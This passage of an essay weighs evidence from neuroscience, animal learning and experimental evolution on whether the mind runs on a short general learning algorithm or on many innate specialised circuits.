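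Yang and colleagues tried simpler biases on models with 10 million words of text. They trained one model on nested brackets before it saw any English. They made another's attention follow the grammatical structure of each sentence, which an existing program identified. They made a third favour recent words early in training, to imitate a young child's short memory. Attention to structure and short memory improved general grammar the most, but none of the three biases helped consistently with the four difficult constructions. Attention to structure helped with questions and reflexives, while training on brackets combined with a short memory helped with islands. If every difficult construction needed its own bias, the specification would grow with each one, much as it does with separate modules. So far researchers have tried only a few biases, each in one form and on the smallest amount of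 text.

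## Evidence from brains

Matched-input experiments can show that a procedure is enough to produce an ability, but not that evolution built one like it. Brains provide more direct evidence of what evolution built. Most of the dispute concerns the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that handles vision, hearing, movement, language and planning. If the whole sheet runs one learning algorithm, a short specification repeated many times could account for most of the human mind, whereas the specification is longer if each area has its own innate computation.

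### One circuit, many jobs

In the 1970s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole cortex is made of repeated copies of one basic circuit, a narrow column of neurons that runs through its layers. On this view, visual cortex differs from auditory cortex mainly because its signals come from the eyes. The modern version, called cortical uniformity, is that every area runs more or less the same algorithm.

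Byrnes finds support for this in the fairly smooth gradation of the cortical sheet from three layers in some parts to six in others. The settings of a single algorithm can easily change gradually, but one algorithm could not turn into an unrelated one through small steps that were each useful. He also thinks uniformity implies learning. Adult cortical areas do very different things, so if they all run the same algorithm, the differences must come from what each has learned.

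That inference has a gap, because two areas could have the same anatomy but different innate connection strengths, just as two identical chips can hold different software. Compact wiring rules might set these strengths in groups.

Recent surveys of cell types give the uniformity hypothesis some support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews atlases that sort mouse neurons by which genes they use. Different parts of the cortex contain largely the same types, with modest local variations, and the same is true within the striatum and within the cerebellum. Most of the diversity is in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, where small neighbouring regions have their own types. Biologists once expected the cortex to have the most types, and one estimate was as high as 1,000.

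However, Gary Marcus, Adam Marblestone and Thomas Dean argued in 2014 that the cortex performs many different computations. A short list of cell types does not refute them, because the same cell types can form circuits that compute different things. Cortical areas also differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their cells and their connections to the rest of the brain. Byrnes treats such differences as settings of one algorithm. Whether they are called settings or separate algorithms matters little for description length, because the genome needs bits to specify them either way.

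### Ferrets that saw with auditory cortex

If a cortical area's input determines what it does, sending visual signals to auditory cortex should make it work like visual cortex. Normally, signals from the eyes and ears pass through separate relays in the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, operated on ferrets one day after birth. They cut off the auditory relay's usual input and destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that many fibres from the eye normally grow into. Some of these fibres grew into the auditory relay instead, and it passed their signals on to auditory cortex. The surgery did not alter the fibres from the relay to the cortex.

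When the ferrets had grown up, the researchers showed them stripes at various angles. In normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to edges at one angle, and cells that respond best to the same angle sit together. In places these groups are arranged around a point in a pinwheel, so that a circle around the point passes through every angle. The rewired auditory cortex had the same kind of map, and its cells were as selective for angle as those in visual cortex. In two normal ferrets, stripes produced no such activity in auditory cortex.

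The wiring within the cortex had changed too. Sharma and colleagues injected a tracer at single spots and looked for the cells connected to each one.

| Measure | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinwheel centres per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual map |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Length of the connected region (mm) | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

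The map was less orderly than the one in visual cortex, with larger and less regularly spaced groups. In earlier recordings from rewired ferrets, each cell also covered a larger part of the scene and responded less well. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) report in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that rewiring also changed the connections between the two halves of the brain.

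A map does not prove that a ferret can use it to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes a test in which researchers rewired only one half of the brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal half and right when they heard a sound. When the researchers then showed a light to the rewired half, the ferrets went left, so they were treating the signal in their auditory cortex as light. Destroying that cortex greatly reduced their response to light, while destroying the usual visual relay made no significant difference. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones with the rewired pathway, though their vision was less sharp than normal. Visual input also seems to damage the tuning of auditory cortex, which is the subject of a 2012 paper by Mao and Pallas listed by Georgia State University.

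Cannell thinks such experiments, together with evidence from blind people, rule out complex innate circuits specialised for particular tasks in the cortex. Makin and Krakauer (2023) draw a much weaker conclusion in *Against cortical reorganisation*. They accept that the rewired cortex guided visual behaviour, but point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light, which does not require a map of angles. Telling coarse stripes from fine ones requires more than detection, but it still does not show that the ferrets used the map.

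Makin and Krakauer also stress that the two areas were alike to begin with. Both receive input in the same middle layer, amplify it through feedback and sharpen it through inhibition between neighbours. The researchers who ran the behavioural test themselves suggested that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality". This is close to Mountcastle's proposal, so even the sceptical reading supports a common procedure across the senses, though not across the whole cortex. Makin and Krakauer call it an open question whether the result would have been the same in prefrontal cortex, which has a different layout and is important for planning.

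### Blindness and sensory substitution

Blindness from birth provides a similar natural experiment, because the visual cortex never receives visual input. Parts of it become active when people born blind read braille or listen to complex sounds. In one study, magnetic pulses that briefly disrupted the cortex at the back of the head doubled the number of errors blind people made when reading braille. Some researchers conclude that the visual cortex has learned to process touch.

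Makin and Krakauer raise several doubts about this. The pulses disrupted reading more when aimed at visual cortex than when aimed at the area that handles touch from the reading hand, which is odd if visual cortex only assists that area. In a later experiment, pulses over visual cortex impaired blind people's processing of word meanings, so the braille errors may have come more from disrupted language than from disrupted touch. Such pulses also affect areas beyond their target. Later work found the non-visual activity mostly in higher visual areas, some of which respond to touch in sighted people too. Blindness may therefore strengthen a connection that everyone has.

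Sensory substitution devices convert information from one sense into another. One device turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touches on the tongue, and blind users can learn to locate and recognise objects with it. Evolution cannot have produced a circuit for seeing with the tongue, so this is good evidence that people can learn to interpret an unfamiliar kind of signal. But it does not show that any piece of cortex could have learned the task, because the users' other brain areas still work, and users may learn to send the new signals to circuits that already suit it.

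### Reorganisation or hidden abilities

Makin and Krakauer apply the same reasoning to injuries, arguing that when a brain area seems to take over a lost function, it usually had some of that ability already, and the injury made it more prominent. In mice, each whisker has its own small patch of cortex. After a stroke destroyed one patch, cells in the neighbouring patches did not switch to the whisker that patch had served. Some had already responded to that whisker before the stroke, and their responses grew stronger only when experimenters plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it.

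In a more famous example, researchers covered one eye of a newborn kitten for several months. Afterwards, nearly all the cells in its visual cortex responded only to the eye that had stayed open. But in a normal cat most of these cells receive some input from both eyes, so the kitten's brain only had to strengthen one input and weaken the other.

Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong impairments, which is harder for a strong version of the universal learner hypothesis to explain. If any part of the cortex could learn any ability, the undamaged parts should be able to take over the lost functions during childhood. Some of these children learn to speak normally after damage to the left side of the brain, which language usually depends on most. But their language then relies on matching areas on the right, which take part in language in healthy people too. Defenders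 of a universal learner can reply that large strokes also destroy the fibres that carry signals between areas, and an area cannot learn from signals it does not receive.

Amputation has long been the standard example of reorganisation in adults. A strip of cortex contains a map of the body in which the hand is next to the face. *Implications of CI therapy for visual deficit training* describes an experiment in which researchers cut the nerves from a monkey's arm. They later found that the entire arm region of the map, 10 to 14 millimetres across, responded to stimulation of the face.

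Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, tested this directly in three adults who were about to lose an arm. They scanned each person twice before the operation and two or three times afterwards, up to five years later in one case. After the operation, the participants tried to move the fingers of their phantom hand, which they could still feel, and their brain activity looked much as it had before. A program trained to identify finger movements from the earlier scans could still do so in the last ones, with 90, 67 and 89 per cent accuracy for the three people, all above chance. The area for the lips had not spread into the area for the hand, either in these three people or in 26 others who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average.

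Earlier researchers missed this because they tested only the body parts that remained. A patch of cortex that responds weakly to the lips but strongly to a phantom hand looks like lip cortex if researchers don't ask the person to move that hand.

This is strong evidence that adult body maps are stable, but we can infer little from it about where the maps came from. A learned map can be as stable as an innate one, just as an artificial network keeps its weights once training ends. Schone and colleagues mention that other researchers have observed remapping in children. On origins, Makin and Krakauer argue that the body map is largely in place at birth, although a fetus has little room to move. But a fetus does move and feel its own body, so some learning could happen before birth.

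### Specialised regions

Supporters of evolved modularity point out that adults have brain areas that respond mainly to faces, places or bodies, in much the same positions from person to person. Damage to the face area can leave someone unable to recognise faces while the rest of their vision is nearly normal. Researchers scanning babies between two and nine months old have also found responses to faces, bodies and scenes in roughly the adult positions.

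Damage to a brain area would cause the same problem whether its specialisation was learned or innate, so the effects of injury cannot show which it was. The scans of babies are better evidence, but even they had time to learn. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for about 4 million seconds, and many of those seconds will have included a face. Artificial networks show that experience can produce specialisation. When one network learns to recognise both faces and other objects, some of its units come to matter mainly for faces, although nobody reserved any for this.

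Such networks do not explain why the human face area is nearly always in the same place. If engineers train a network twice from different random weights, different units usually specialise in a given task. The usual reply is that a brain's inputs always arrive at the same places. Fibres from the centre of the eye, for example, end in a predictable part of visual cortex, and people tend to look straight at faces. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes adds that a newborn's brainstem seems to direct attention towards faces. Fixed wiring and a crude face detector could therefore lead one learning procedure to build a face area in the same place in everyone. That requires some innate information, but less than a complete innate system for recognising faces would.

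### Byrnes's division of the brain

Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem is the most detailed proposal for combining a general learner with innate structure. The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex and striatum (together about 80 per cent of the brain's volume) and the cerebellum (about 10 per cent). Byrnes defines the cortex broadly to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Until July 2024 he held that the whole telencephalon, the large upper part of the brain, learns from scratch, but he has since excluded one part, the pallidum.

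Byrnes says a brain region "learns from scratch" if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance. So anything useful a newborn does without learning must come from the Steering Subsystem. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit that detects a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a hawk, and connects directly to a circuit for running away. Genes could not attach the escape response to whichever cells in visual cortex come to represent a hawk, for the reason Turner gives about learned concepts. Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the cortex and once in the brainstem.

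He cites researchers who think the cortex does not control eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains control gradually over the first year and beyond. But evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. Two well-known books report that newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, which would be an impressive innate skill. Newborns also stick out their tongues in response to flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may not be imitating.

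The Steering Subsystem also changes with experience, but in a more limited way. A mouse that wins many fights becomes more aggressive because one connection in its hypothalamus strengthens with each win. That connection works like a counter and could not learn anything else. A system that learns from scratch may have millions of adjustable connections, and usually learns more when it has more.

Chen and Macosko use Byrnes's two subsystems to explain their results about cell types. A general learner can grow by adding copies of the same circuit. In about 6 million years, the cortex in the human line doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's, mainly because the cells that produce neurons divided more, which did not require many new cell types. The circuits for the hundreds of innate behaviours cannot grow this way, because each behaviour needs its own inputs, outputs and timing. Swallowing,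 for example, uses dozens of muscles in a precise order, and its circuit must track breathing so that food does not enter the lungs.

If this is right, most of a brain's volume can be a simple learner even though most of its specification describes something else. In the figures below, the number of cortical areas comes from a published map of the human cortex, and the rest are illustrative.

| Part of the initial system | Calculation | Bits |
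|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | | 1,000 |
| Settings for 180 cortical areas | 180 × 100 | 18,000 |
| Which areas connect to which | 180 × 180 × 1 | 32,400 |
| Innate circuits in the Steering Subsystem | 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In this example, the learning rule accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the total and the innate circuits for 95 per cent. The brain would look simple to someone who studied only the cortex and complex to someone who studied only the brainstem.

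### Objections to learning from scratch

Neuroscientists have several objections to Byrnes's division. One is that cells in a kitten's visual cortex prefer edges at particular angles even if its eyelids stay shut from birth. Natural selection would plausibly have favored an innate preference of this kind, since edges have been useful for as long as animals have had eyes. A possible reply is that the cortex learned about edges before birth or soon after, and that its training data may have been the waves of activity that sweep across the retina before it can see. Whether this counts as learning or as part of the innate plan is partly a matter of definition, because the waves come from the genome.

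It is also unclear when a brain's starting state ends and its learning begins. Activity changes the circuit while neurons are still moving into place and forming and losing connections. A developing brain therefore has no equivalent of the moment just before a program is trained, when an engineer can stop and inspect the weights.

A more serious difficulty is that innate knowledge need not be in the starting weights. A learning rule could quickly push random initial connections towards a particular arrangement, whatever the animal experienced. Such a system would meet Byrnes's definition, yet its rule would contain nearly all of its knowledge. Byrnes nevertheless thinks the brain's algorithm is simple because people invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything our ancestors dealt with. He can imagine how a procedure based on broad regularities, such as things often being made of other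 things, could get that far, but not how a large collection of special tricks could. This is a good reason to think that some part of human learning is very general.

### The mushroom body and the cerebellum

The mushroom body, a part of the insect brain that learns about smells, is a much smaller learner. Its main cells, called Kenyon cells, each receive signals from a few odour channels and fire only when enough of those channels are active together. Kenyon cells connect to output neurons that make the insect approach or avoid a smell, and learning changes the strength of these connections.

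Suppose chemicals A and B each indicate food when they occur alone, but poison when they occur together. A neuron that only adds up weighted signals from A and B cannot learn this, because if each has a positive weight, their sum is positive too. The problem becomes easy with a third cell that fires only when both are present. If the three weights are 1, 1 and −3, then A alone scores 1, B alone scores 1, and the mixture scores 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. A one-line rule can find these weights:

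Δw = η(R − V)x

Here Δw is the change in a weight, η is the learning rate, R is +1 for food and −1 for poison, V is the score the circuit gave, and x is 1 if the cell fired and 0 otherwise. All the weights start at zero. If η is 0.1, the first meal that smells of A raises the weight of A's cell to 0.1. After many meals of all three kinds, the weights settle near 1, 1 and −3. The rules for real synapses are messier but depend on similar information.

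The insect does not know in advance which combinations will matter, so it needs many of them. Byrnes thinks that random wiring supplies them, at least on a small scale. If 2,000 cells each sample 7 of 50 odour channels, roughly the scale of a fruit fly's mushroom body, listing every connection would take about 79,000 bits. An instruction to connect each cell to seven channels at random would take very few. Genetically identical flies have differently wired Kenyon cells. If the wiring is random, genes cannot specify which cell receives which combination, so they cannot set useful output weights in advance and the circuit has to learn them from scratch.

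The cerebellum has a similar design on a much larger scale. Its 50 billion granule cells, more than half the neurons in a human brain, are thought to mix their inputs in the same way. Byrnes believes the input layer of many cortical areas does this too, but the evidence is weaker. Neighbouring cells in that layer tend to respond to similar things, their connections to the next layer are not random in adults, and some areas, including motor cortex, largely lack this layer.

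Nothing in this circuit's learning rule is specific to smells, so it would work equally well with sights or sounds. The human cerebellum contributes to movement, language, thought and emotion, and some researchers think it performs the same computation for all of them, though there is no consensus. But the circuit has limits. Fifty channels form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and more than 10¹⁵ combinations in total, so no brain could have a cell for each. Since only one layer learns, the circuit also cannot build new concepts from ones it has learned, and it depends on other parts of the brain for signals about what was good or bad. This kind of learner is therefore not sufficient for human intelligence. It is not strictly necessary either, since people born without a cerebellum can, as Byrnes notes, live independently and hold down a job.

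Even a fly combines its learner with innate circuits. Odour signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which Byrnes assigns to the fly's Steering Subsystem. He thinks the mushroom body and the human cortex descend from the same structure in an ancestor that lived about 700 million years ago. If so, a compact learner may have evolved only once and then persisted. Separate origins would be better evidence that such learners evolve easily. In either case, the human cortex has had hundreds of millions of years to acquire features that the mushroom body lacks, so the simplicity of the fly's learner does not show that ours is simple.

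## Evidence from animal learning

The rule in the mushroom-body example has almost the same form as one that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain how animals learn that one event signals another. If a single rule of this kind underlies most animal learning, evolution has produced a short, general learner at least once and kept it in very different species. But animals learn some things far more readily than others, and some of what they learn is hard to explain with any such rule.

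### One rule across species

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each signal has a strength V, which measures how strongly the animal associates it with an outcome such as food or a shock. After each trial, the strength of every signal that was present changes by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here αᵢ depends on how noticeable signal i is, β depends on the outcome, λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the signals present. Suppose a light and a tone come on together just before a shock. Let λ be 1, and let αβ be 0.3 for the light and 0.1 for the tone.

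| Trial | ΣV before | λ − ΣV | Light gains | Tone gains | ΣV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The animal learns less on the second trial because the shock surprises it less. If the light alone had already reached a strength of 1, the tone would gain nothing. Animals do behave this way, and psychologists call the effect blocking.

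The rule fit general-process learning theory, as Domjan (2015) calls it in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. This theory holds that the principles of learning are universal, so researchers can discover them by watching rats press levers or pigeons peck keys. In a psychology textbook, Myers quotes Gregory Kimble's 1956 claim that an animal can learn to make almost any response to any stimulus it can perceive.

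Euan Macphail went further in *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), arguing that nobody had shown any difference in intelligence, of degree or of kind, among vertebrates other than humans. When a goldfish fails a test that a monkey passes, the test may just suit the monkey's eyes, hands or appetite better. This argument is a useful warning against careless comparisons, but Macphail's claim is hard to refute because a defender can always propose another way the test favored one species.

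Associative learning is widespread. *An associative account of collective learning* gives roundworms, tardigrades, macaques and humans as examples of animals that do it. There is also some evidence that different associations depend on shared mechanisms. Smith, Honegger and colleagues (2022), in *Idiosyncratic learning performance in flies*, trained genetically identical flies and found that the ones that learned well when a smell was paired with a shock also tended to learn well when it was paired with a bitter taste.

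### How far association can reach

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can teach an animal to repeat an act that food follows at once. It cannot teach an act that only makes the next step possible. Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016), in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*, remove this limit by letting situations become rewarding in themselves. Their model, which they call chaining, has two learning equations:

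Δv = αᵥ(u + w − v)

Δw₀ = α_w(u + w − w₀)

Here v is the value of an act in the present situation, and w₀ is the learned value of that situation. The next situation has an innate value u and a learned value w, and the two α's are learning rates. Value spreads backwards from something with innate value, such as food, to earlier and earlier steps. For example, once a dog has learned that food follows a click, it will work for the click alone. Reinforcement learning programs use closely related equations.

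The best evidence that animals learn like this is an experiment by Cronin in which pigeons usually chose the option that gave no food. They chose between a red and a green light. Pecking red produced a yellow light, then a blue one, then food. Pecking green produced blue, then yellow, then nothing. An animal that understood the whole sequence would have pecked red, but the pigeons chose green about 90 per cent of the time. Blue came just before food, so it gained value, and pecking green was the quickest way to see it. Enquist and colleagues' model also favours green if it has no memory of which light came earlier.

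The model can also learn to give up a small reward now for a larger one later, which many psychologists attribute to special cognitive abilities. *What can associative learning do for planning?* reports simulations that reproduced the main patterns in two well-known planning studies, one with orangutans and bonobos and one with ravens. It concludes only that associative learning remains a possible explanation, because a simulation can match an animal's choices without working the way the animal does.

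Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind extended the case in a 2023 book, arguing that associative learning with some genetic guidance probably explains every sequence of behaviour that animals learn. Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, find much of this persuasive but describe two behaviours that are hard to explain this way. Some birds copy the order of sounds in a song they would not otherwise have produced. Baboons that overhear a quarrel respond differently depending on whether it is within a family or between families, which suggests that they keep track of current kinship and rank. An associative model can take "a threat from a dominant animal" as its input, but recognising such a threat may require most of the intelligence that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

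### Taste, illness and shock

*Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966) reports the most famous evidence against general-process theory. Thirsty rats licked a spout that delivered sweetened water, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Radiation or lithium then made some rats ill, while others received a shock to the feet. In later tests that presented the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more, while the shocked rats avoided the light and noise much more.

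The reversal rules out two simple explanations. If tastes were just more noticeable than lights, rats would associate tastes more easily with both illness and shock. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, it would produce more learning about both signals.

Domjan points out that the original experiment had no control groups. Illness might make rats wary of any taste for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, even if they had learned no association. Miller and Domjan found in 1981 that both effects exist but are brief. They then gave rats a single pairing of a taste or a light with either illness or shock, and gave each rat the other punishment the next day, so that all the rats had experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the taste if it had been paired with illness and the light if it had been paired with shock. They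 showed no sign of having learned to associate the taste with shock or the light with illness.

Adult rats might associate taste with illness because they have learned from experience that food causes stomach trouble. To test this, Gemberling and Domjan used one-day-old rats. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers replaced the light with the feel of smooth cardboard. The pups associated the taste with illness and the cardboard with shock, but not the taste with shock or the cardboard with illness. The bias is therefore very probably innate.

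Martin Seligman proposed in 1970 that associations lie on a scale of preparedness. Animals form prepared associations after very little experience, unprepared ones after more, and contraprepared ones with great difficulty or not at all. Hamsters, for example, readily learn to dig or rear up for food, but not to groom for it.

### Biased settings for one rule

The original Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot produce Garcia and Koelling's result, because its learning rate is the product of one number for the signal and one for the outcome. If the signal's number, α, is larger for taste than for light, the learning rate is higher for taste whatever the outcome. Enquist and colleagues instead let the learning rate depend on the pair of signal and outcome. The same equation then reproduces the result if the rate is high for taste with illness and for light with shock, and near zero for the other two pairs.

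Prepared learning need not add much to the description length of a short specification. Suppose an animal distinguishes 10 kinds of signal and 5 kinds of outcome. The original rule needs 15 numbers and the revised one needs 50, which at 4 bits each is 60 bits for the original and 200 for the revision.

A learning rule with enough adjustable settings can fit almost any behaviour. Enquist and colleagues allow every quantity in their model to depend on the situation, the act and the animal's internal state, and they accept that genes could restrict an animal to a single behaviour in some situations. At that extreme, their general learner is a collection of instincts described in different terms. The claim that one rule underlies animal learning is informative only if the rule has few settings compared with the abilities it explains, and nobody has counted the settings for any species.

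Learning across long delays requires a further adjustment. Adult rats can associate a taste with an illness that begins hours later, while other kinds of association usually fail after much shorter gaps. The one-day-old pups already had the bias towards associating taste with illness, but they learned only if the injection came immediately after the taste. The bias and the ability to learn across long delays can therefore develop separately.

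In *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning*, Lotem and Halpern (2025) explain such differences by how quickly memories grow and fade. In their example, the memory of an item gains 1 unit each time the animal encounters it, loses 0.1 units a minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. An item encountered every five minutes becomes permanent in about half an hour, while one encountered once an hour never does. Selection could adapt such a learner to a new way of life by changing a few numbers like these.

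Other specialised memories look less like a change of settings. Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family, can hide 30,000 seeds in a season and remember where they are for months, but it cannot remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute. Enquist and colleagues themselves think that animals have tended to evolve specialised memories like this rather than better general-purpose ones.

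### Navigation and timing

The psychologist C. R. Gallistel thinks the search for a general learning process is a mistake. In *The Organization of Learning* (1990), he argues that animals learn by computing particular quantities, such as distances, directions and times, and that each computation needs its own mechanism.

His best-known example is the desert ant, which wanders in search of food and then runs almost straight home. To do this it must add up the steps of its journey:

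x ← x + d cos θ

y ← y + d sin θ

Here x and y give the ant's position relative to the nest, d is the distance it has just covered and θ is its direction. An ant that goes 30 metres east and 40 metres north ends up 50 metres from home. If an experimenter then moves it, it runs in the direction that would have led home from where it found the food. The ant learns its position from a single journey, without any reward for heading in a particular direction.

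The Rescorla–Wagner rule cannot add up distances, whatever learning rates it uses. A defender of general learning can say that a separate mechanism tracks the ant's position and passes it to an associative learner, which then learns where food tends to be. That is plausible, but it means the ant has at least one specialised mechanism. That mechanism may still have a very short description, since it needs only two running totals, a compass and a way to measure distance.

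Timing poses a different problem for the rule, which is based on the number of trials and not on how long anything lasts. Gallistel and John Gibbon later argued that if experimenters double both the delay before a reward and the time between trials, animals need about the same number of trials to learn. This suggests that animals measure intervals and compare them. It is evidence against Rescorla and Wagner's equation more than against general learning, because animals could compare intervals in the same way for food, shocks and many other outcomes.

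### Learning in time to survive

Cosmides and Tooby's argument about combinatorial explosion applies to the chaining model. If an animal can do m things at each step and only one sequence of l steps is correct, there are mˡ sequences to try. With 10 possible acts and a sequence of 4, Enquist and colleagues calculate that an animal which must start again after every mistake needs at least 10,000 attempts on average. Few animals could make that many attempts to learn a single skill.

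Enquist and colleagues agree that animals could learn only short sequences of acts without help. One source of help is innate guidance about what to try. A young squirrel cannot open nuts, but when it holds one, it mostly turns it, bites it and pries at it. Halving the number of acts an animal tries cuts the number of possible four-step sequences to a sixteenth. Innate rewards and innate attention narrow the search further.

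The environment can also help an animal learn. Wild chimpanzees crack nuts by putting a nut on a stone, picking up a second stone, striking the nut and eating it. Young chimpanzees do about 40 different things with nuts and stones, which makes about 100 million possible sequences of five acts. Enquist and colleagues' simulated chimpanzee learned the right sequence in about 1,500 attempts. It had no special ability to imitate, but most mistakes did not force it to start again, and it occasionally got an open nut, as real infants do by stealing from their mothers. At one attempt a day, 1,500 attempts would take about four years, and real chimpanzees become proficient when they are between three and a half and five years old. The match is encouraging but loose, because the researchers chose the learning rates and left out the difficulty of controlling the hands.

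An experiment with black rats supports the same explanation. Some of these rats strip pine cones for their seeds. Adults that started with closed cones failed to learn this in three months, but some succeeded when given partly opened ones. Young rats raised by skilled mothers learned it consistently, even when they were fostered.

Innate guidance can also go wrong. Keller and Marian Breland trained a raccoon to put a token into a box in exchange for food. It learned quickly, but later began holding on to the token as if it were food. The chaining model reproduces this behavior if the simulated raccoon has an innate tendency to keep hold of things that have become valuable. The tendency speeds up learning in the wild, where such things are usually edible, but makes the animal a less general learner.

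This reply to Cosmides and Tooby keeps the learning rule general but still relies on a lot of innate direction, which they argued a mind needs. It also works better for squirrels than for people, who learn to read music and repair engines without any innate tendency to try the right acts. According to Planer and Tennie, the 2023 book explains this by small, general improvements in how our ancestors represented sequences, along with long childhoods and a culture that provided skills worth copying. They object that long, cooperative childhoods probably began around the time of *Homo erectus*, while clear signs of accumulating culture appear perhaps a million years later.

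### When selection favours learning

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished change between generations from change within a lifetime. Environmental change favors the evolution of learning only when conditions differ from one lifetime to the next but stay fairly consistent within each. An innate response takes fewer resources if nothing changes between generations, and experience is useless if the world changes unpredictably from one moment to the next.

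A simplified case shows how the two combine. An insect has to lay its eggs on one of two fruits. The first fruit is better in a fraction p of generations, where p is at least one half. Early in life the insect tastes both, and this experience correctly indicates the better one with probability q. An insect that always uses the first fruit is right with probability p, and one that follows its experience is right with probability q. Learning is therefore better only if q exceeds p by enough to outweigh the drawbacks of learning.

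For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the insect should stick with the first fruit even after a bad experience with it, because the odds that it is the better fruit are still 0.9 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.8, or 9 to 4. Lange and Sprekeler's simulated agents faced a similar choice, but each test also carried a penalty.

The same reasoning explains prepared learning. If odour predicts danger correctly 90 per cent of the time and colour only 60 per cent, selection should favour animals that learn more readily about odour. Taste is a better guide than sound to what made a rat ill, so this theory predicts Garcia and Koelling's result.

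### Breeding flies that learn

Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, selected populations of flies for learning ability over 51 generations. The flies were first given an orange jelly and a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Several hours later, they chose where to lay eggs when neither jelly contained quinine. The researchers bred only from eggs laid on the flavor that had been free of quinine earlier. They put the quinine in the other flavor in the next generation, so no fixed preference could succeed for long (Zimmer 2008, *New York Times*). The flies learned better within about 15 generations.

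Parasitic wasps responded to selection for learning even faster, improving in all four selected lines within 10 generations. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* describes an experiment in which females laid eggs in hosts on a yellow or blue background, and only those that chose the same colour a day later became parents of the next generation.

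Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens (2014) used flies to test whether selection can also determine *what* an animal learns about. As *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016) explains, the flies' two egg-laying sites differed in smell and colour. In some populations colour was the better guide to which site to avoid, and in others smell was. UMSL (2014), Dunlap's university, reported that after 40 generations some populations learned better about odour than colour and others the reverse, as the researchers' model had predicted. Forty generations is probably too short for a new learning mechanism to evolve, so selection seems more likely to have adjusted an existing one. The experiment does not show whether selection changed the flies' senses, their attention or the learning itself.

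An animal can score better on a learning test without learning any better. In another experiment, *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) bred flies for ten generations, selecting those that passed tests of both learning and memory. The flies' learning did not improve, but their climbing changed, because the task required climbing.

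Better learning also trades off against lifespan in flies. *Learning ability and longevity* reports that flies from lines bred for learning had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than those of unselected flies. Flies bred for long life learned almost 40 per cent less well when young. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, suggests that trade-offs like this may be why wild flies do not already learn as well as they could.

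A later experiment does not fully fit Stephens's model. Laying eggs on the same fruit was always advantageous, yet flies that could also use experience still evolved better learning. Learning may have strengthened a weak innate preference until a stronger one could evolve.

These experiments show that selection can quickly improve a learner and change its biases. They show much less about how hard it is to find a learner in the first place, because every population began with animals that could already learn.

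### What one intelligent species can show

Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that blind evolution could have produced human intelligence even if intelligence is very hard to find. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it evolved. This is called an observation selection effect, because the evidence is bound to look a certain way when someone has to be there to observe it.

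How much the effect matters depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly selected from a class of observers. If that class is "intelligent beings that evolved", every member finds intelligence in its past, so our existence does not favour either hypothesis. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. If the two hypotheses started out equally likely, the easy hypothesis becomes about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the hard one. Shulman and Bostrom note that many will object to settling a scientific question with so little evidence.

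The selection effect weakens the argument from simplicity less than it weakens the claim that intelligence is easy to evolve, because the argument can compare two routes to intelligence. Suppose a short general learner leads to intelligent beings on one planet in a million, and a large set of modules does so on one in a billion. Intelligence is rare either way, but if all planets with intelligent life have equal populations, about 999 in every 1,000 intelligent beings have the general learner. A bias towards simple designs could therefore make it probable that ours is simple, but the existence of one intelligent species is no evidence that evolution has such a bias.

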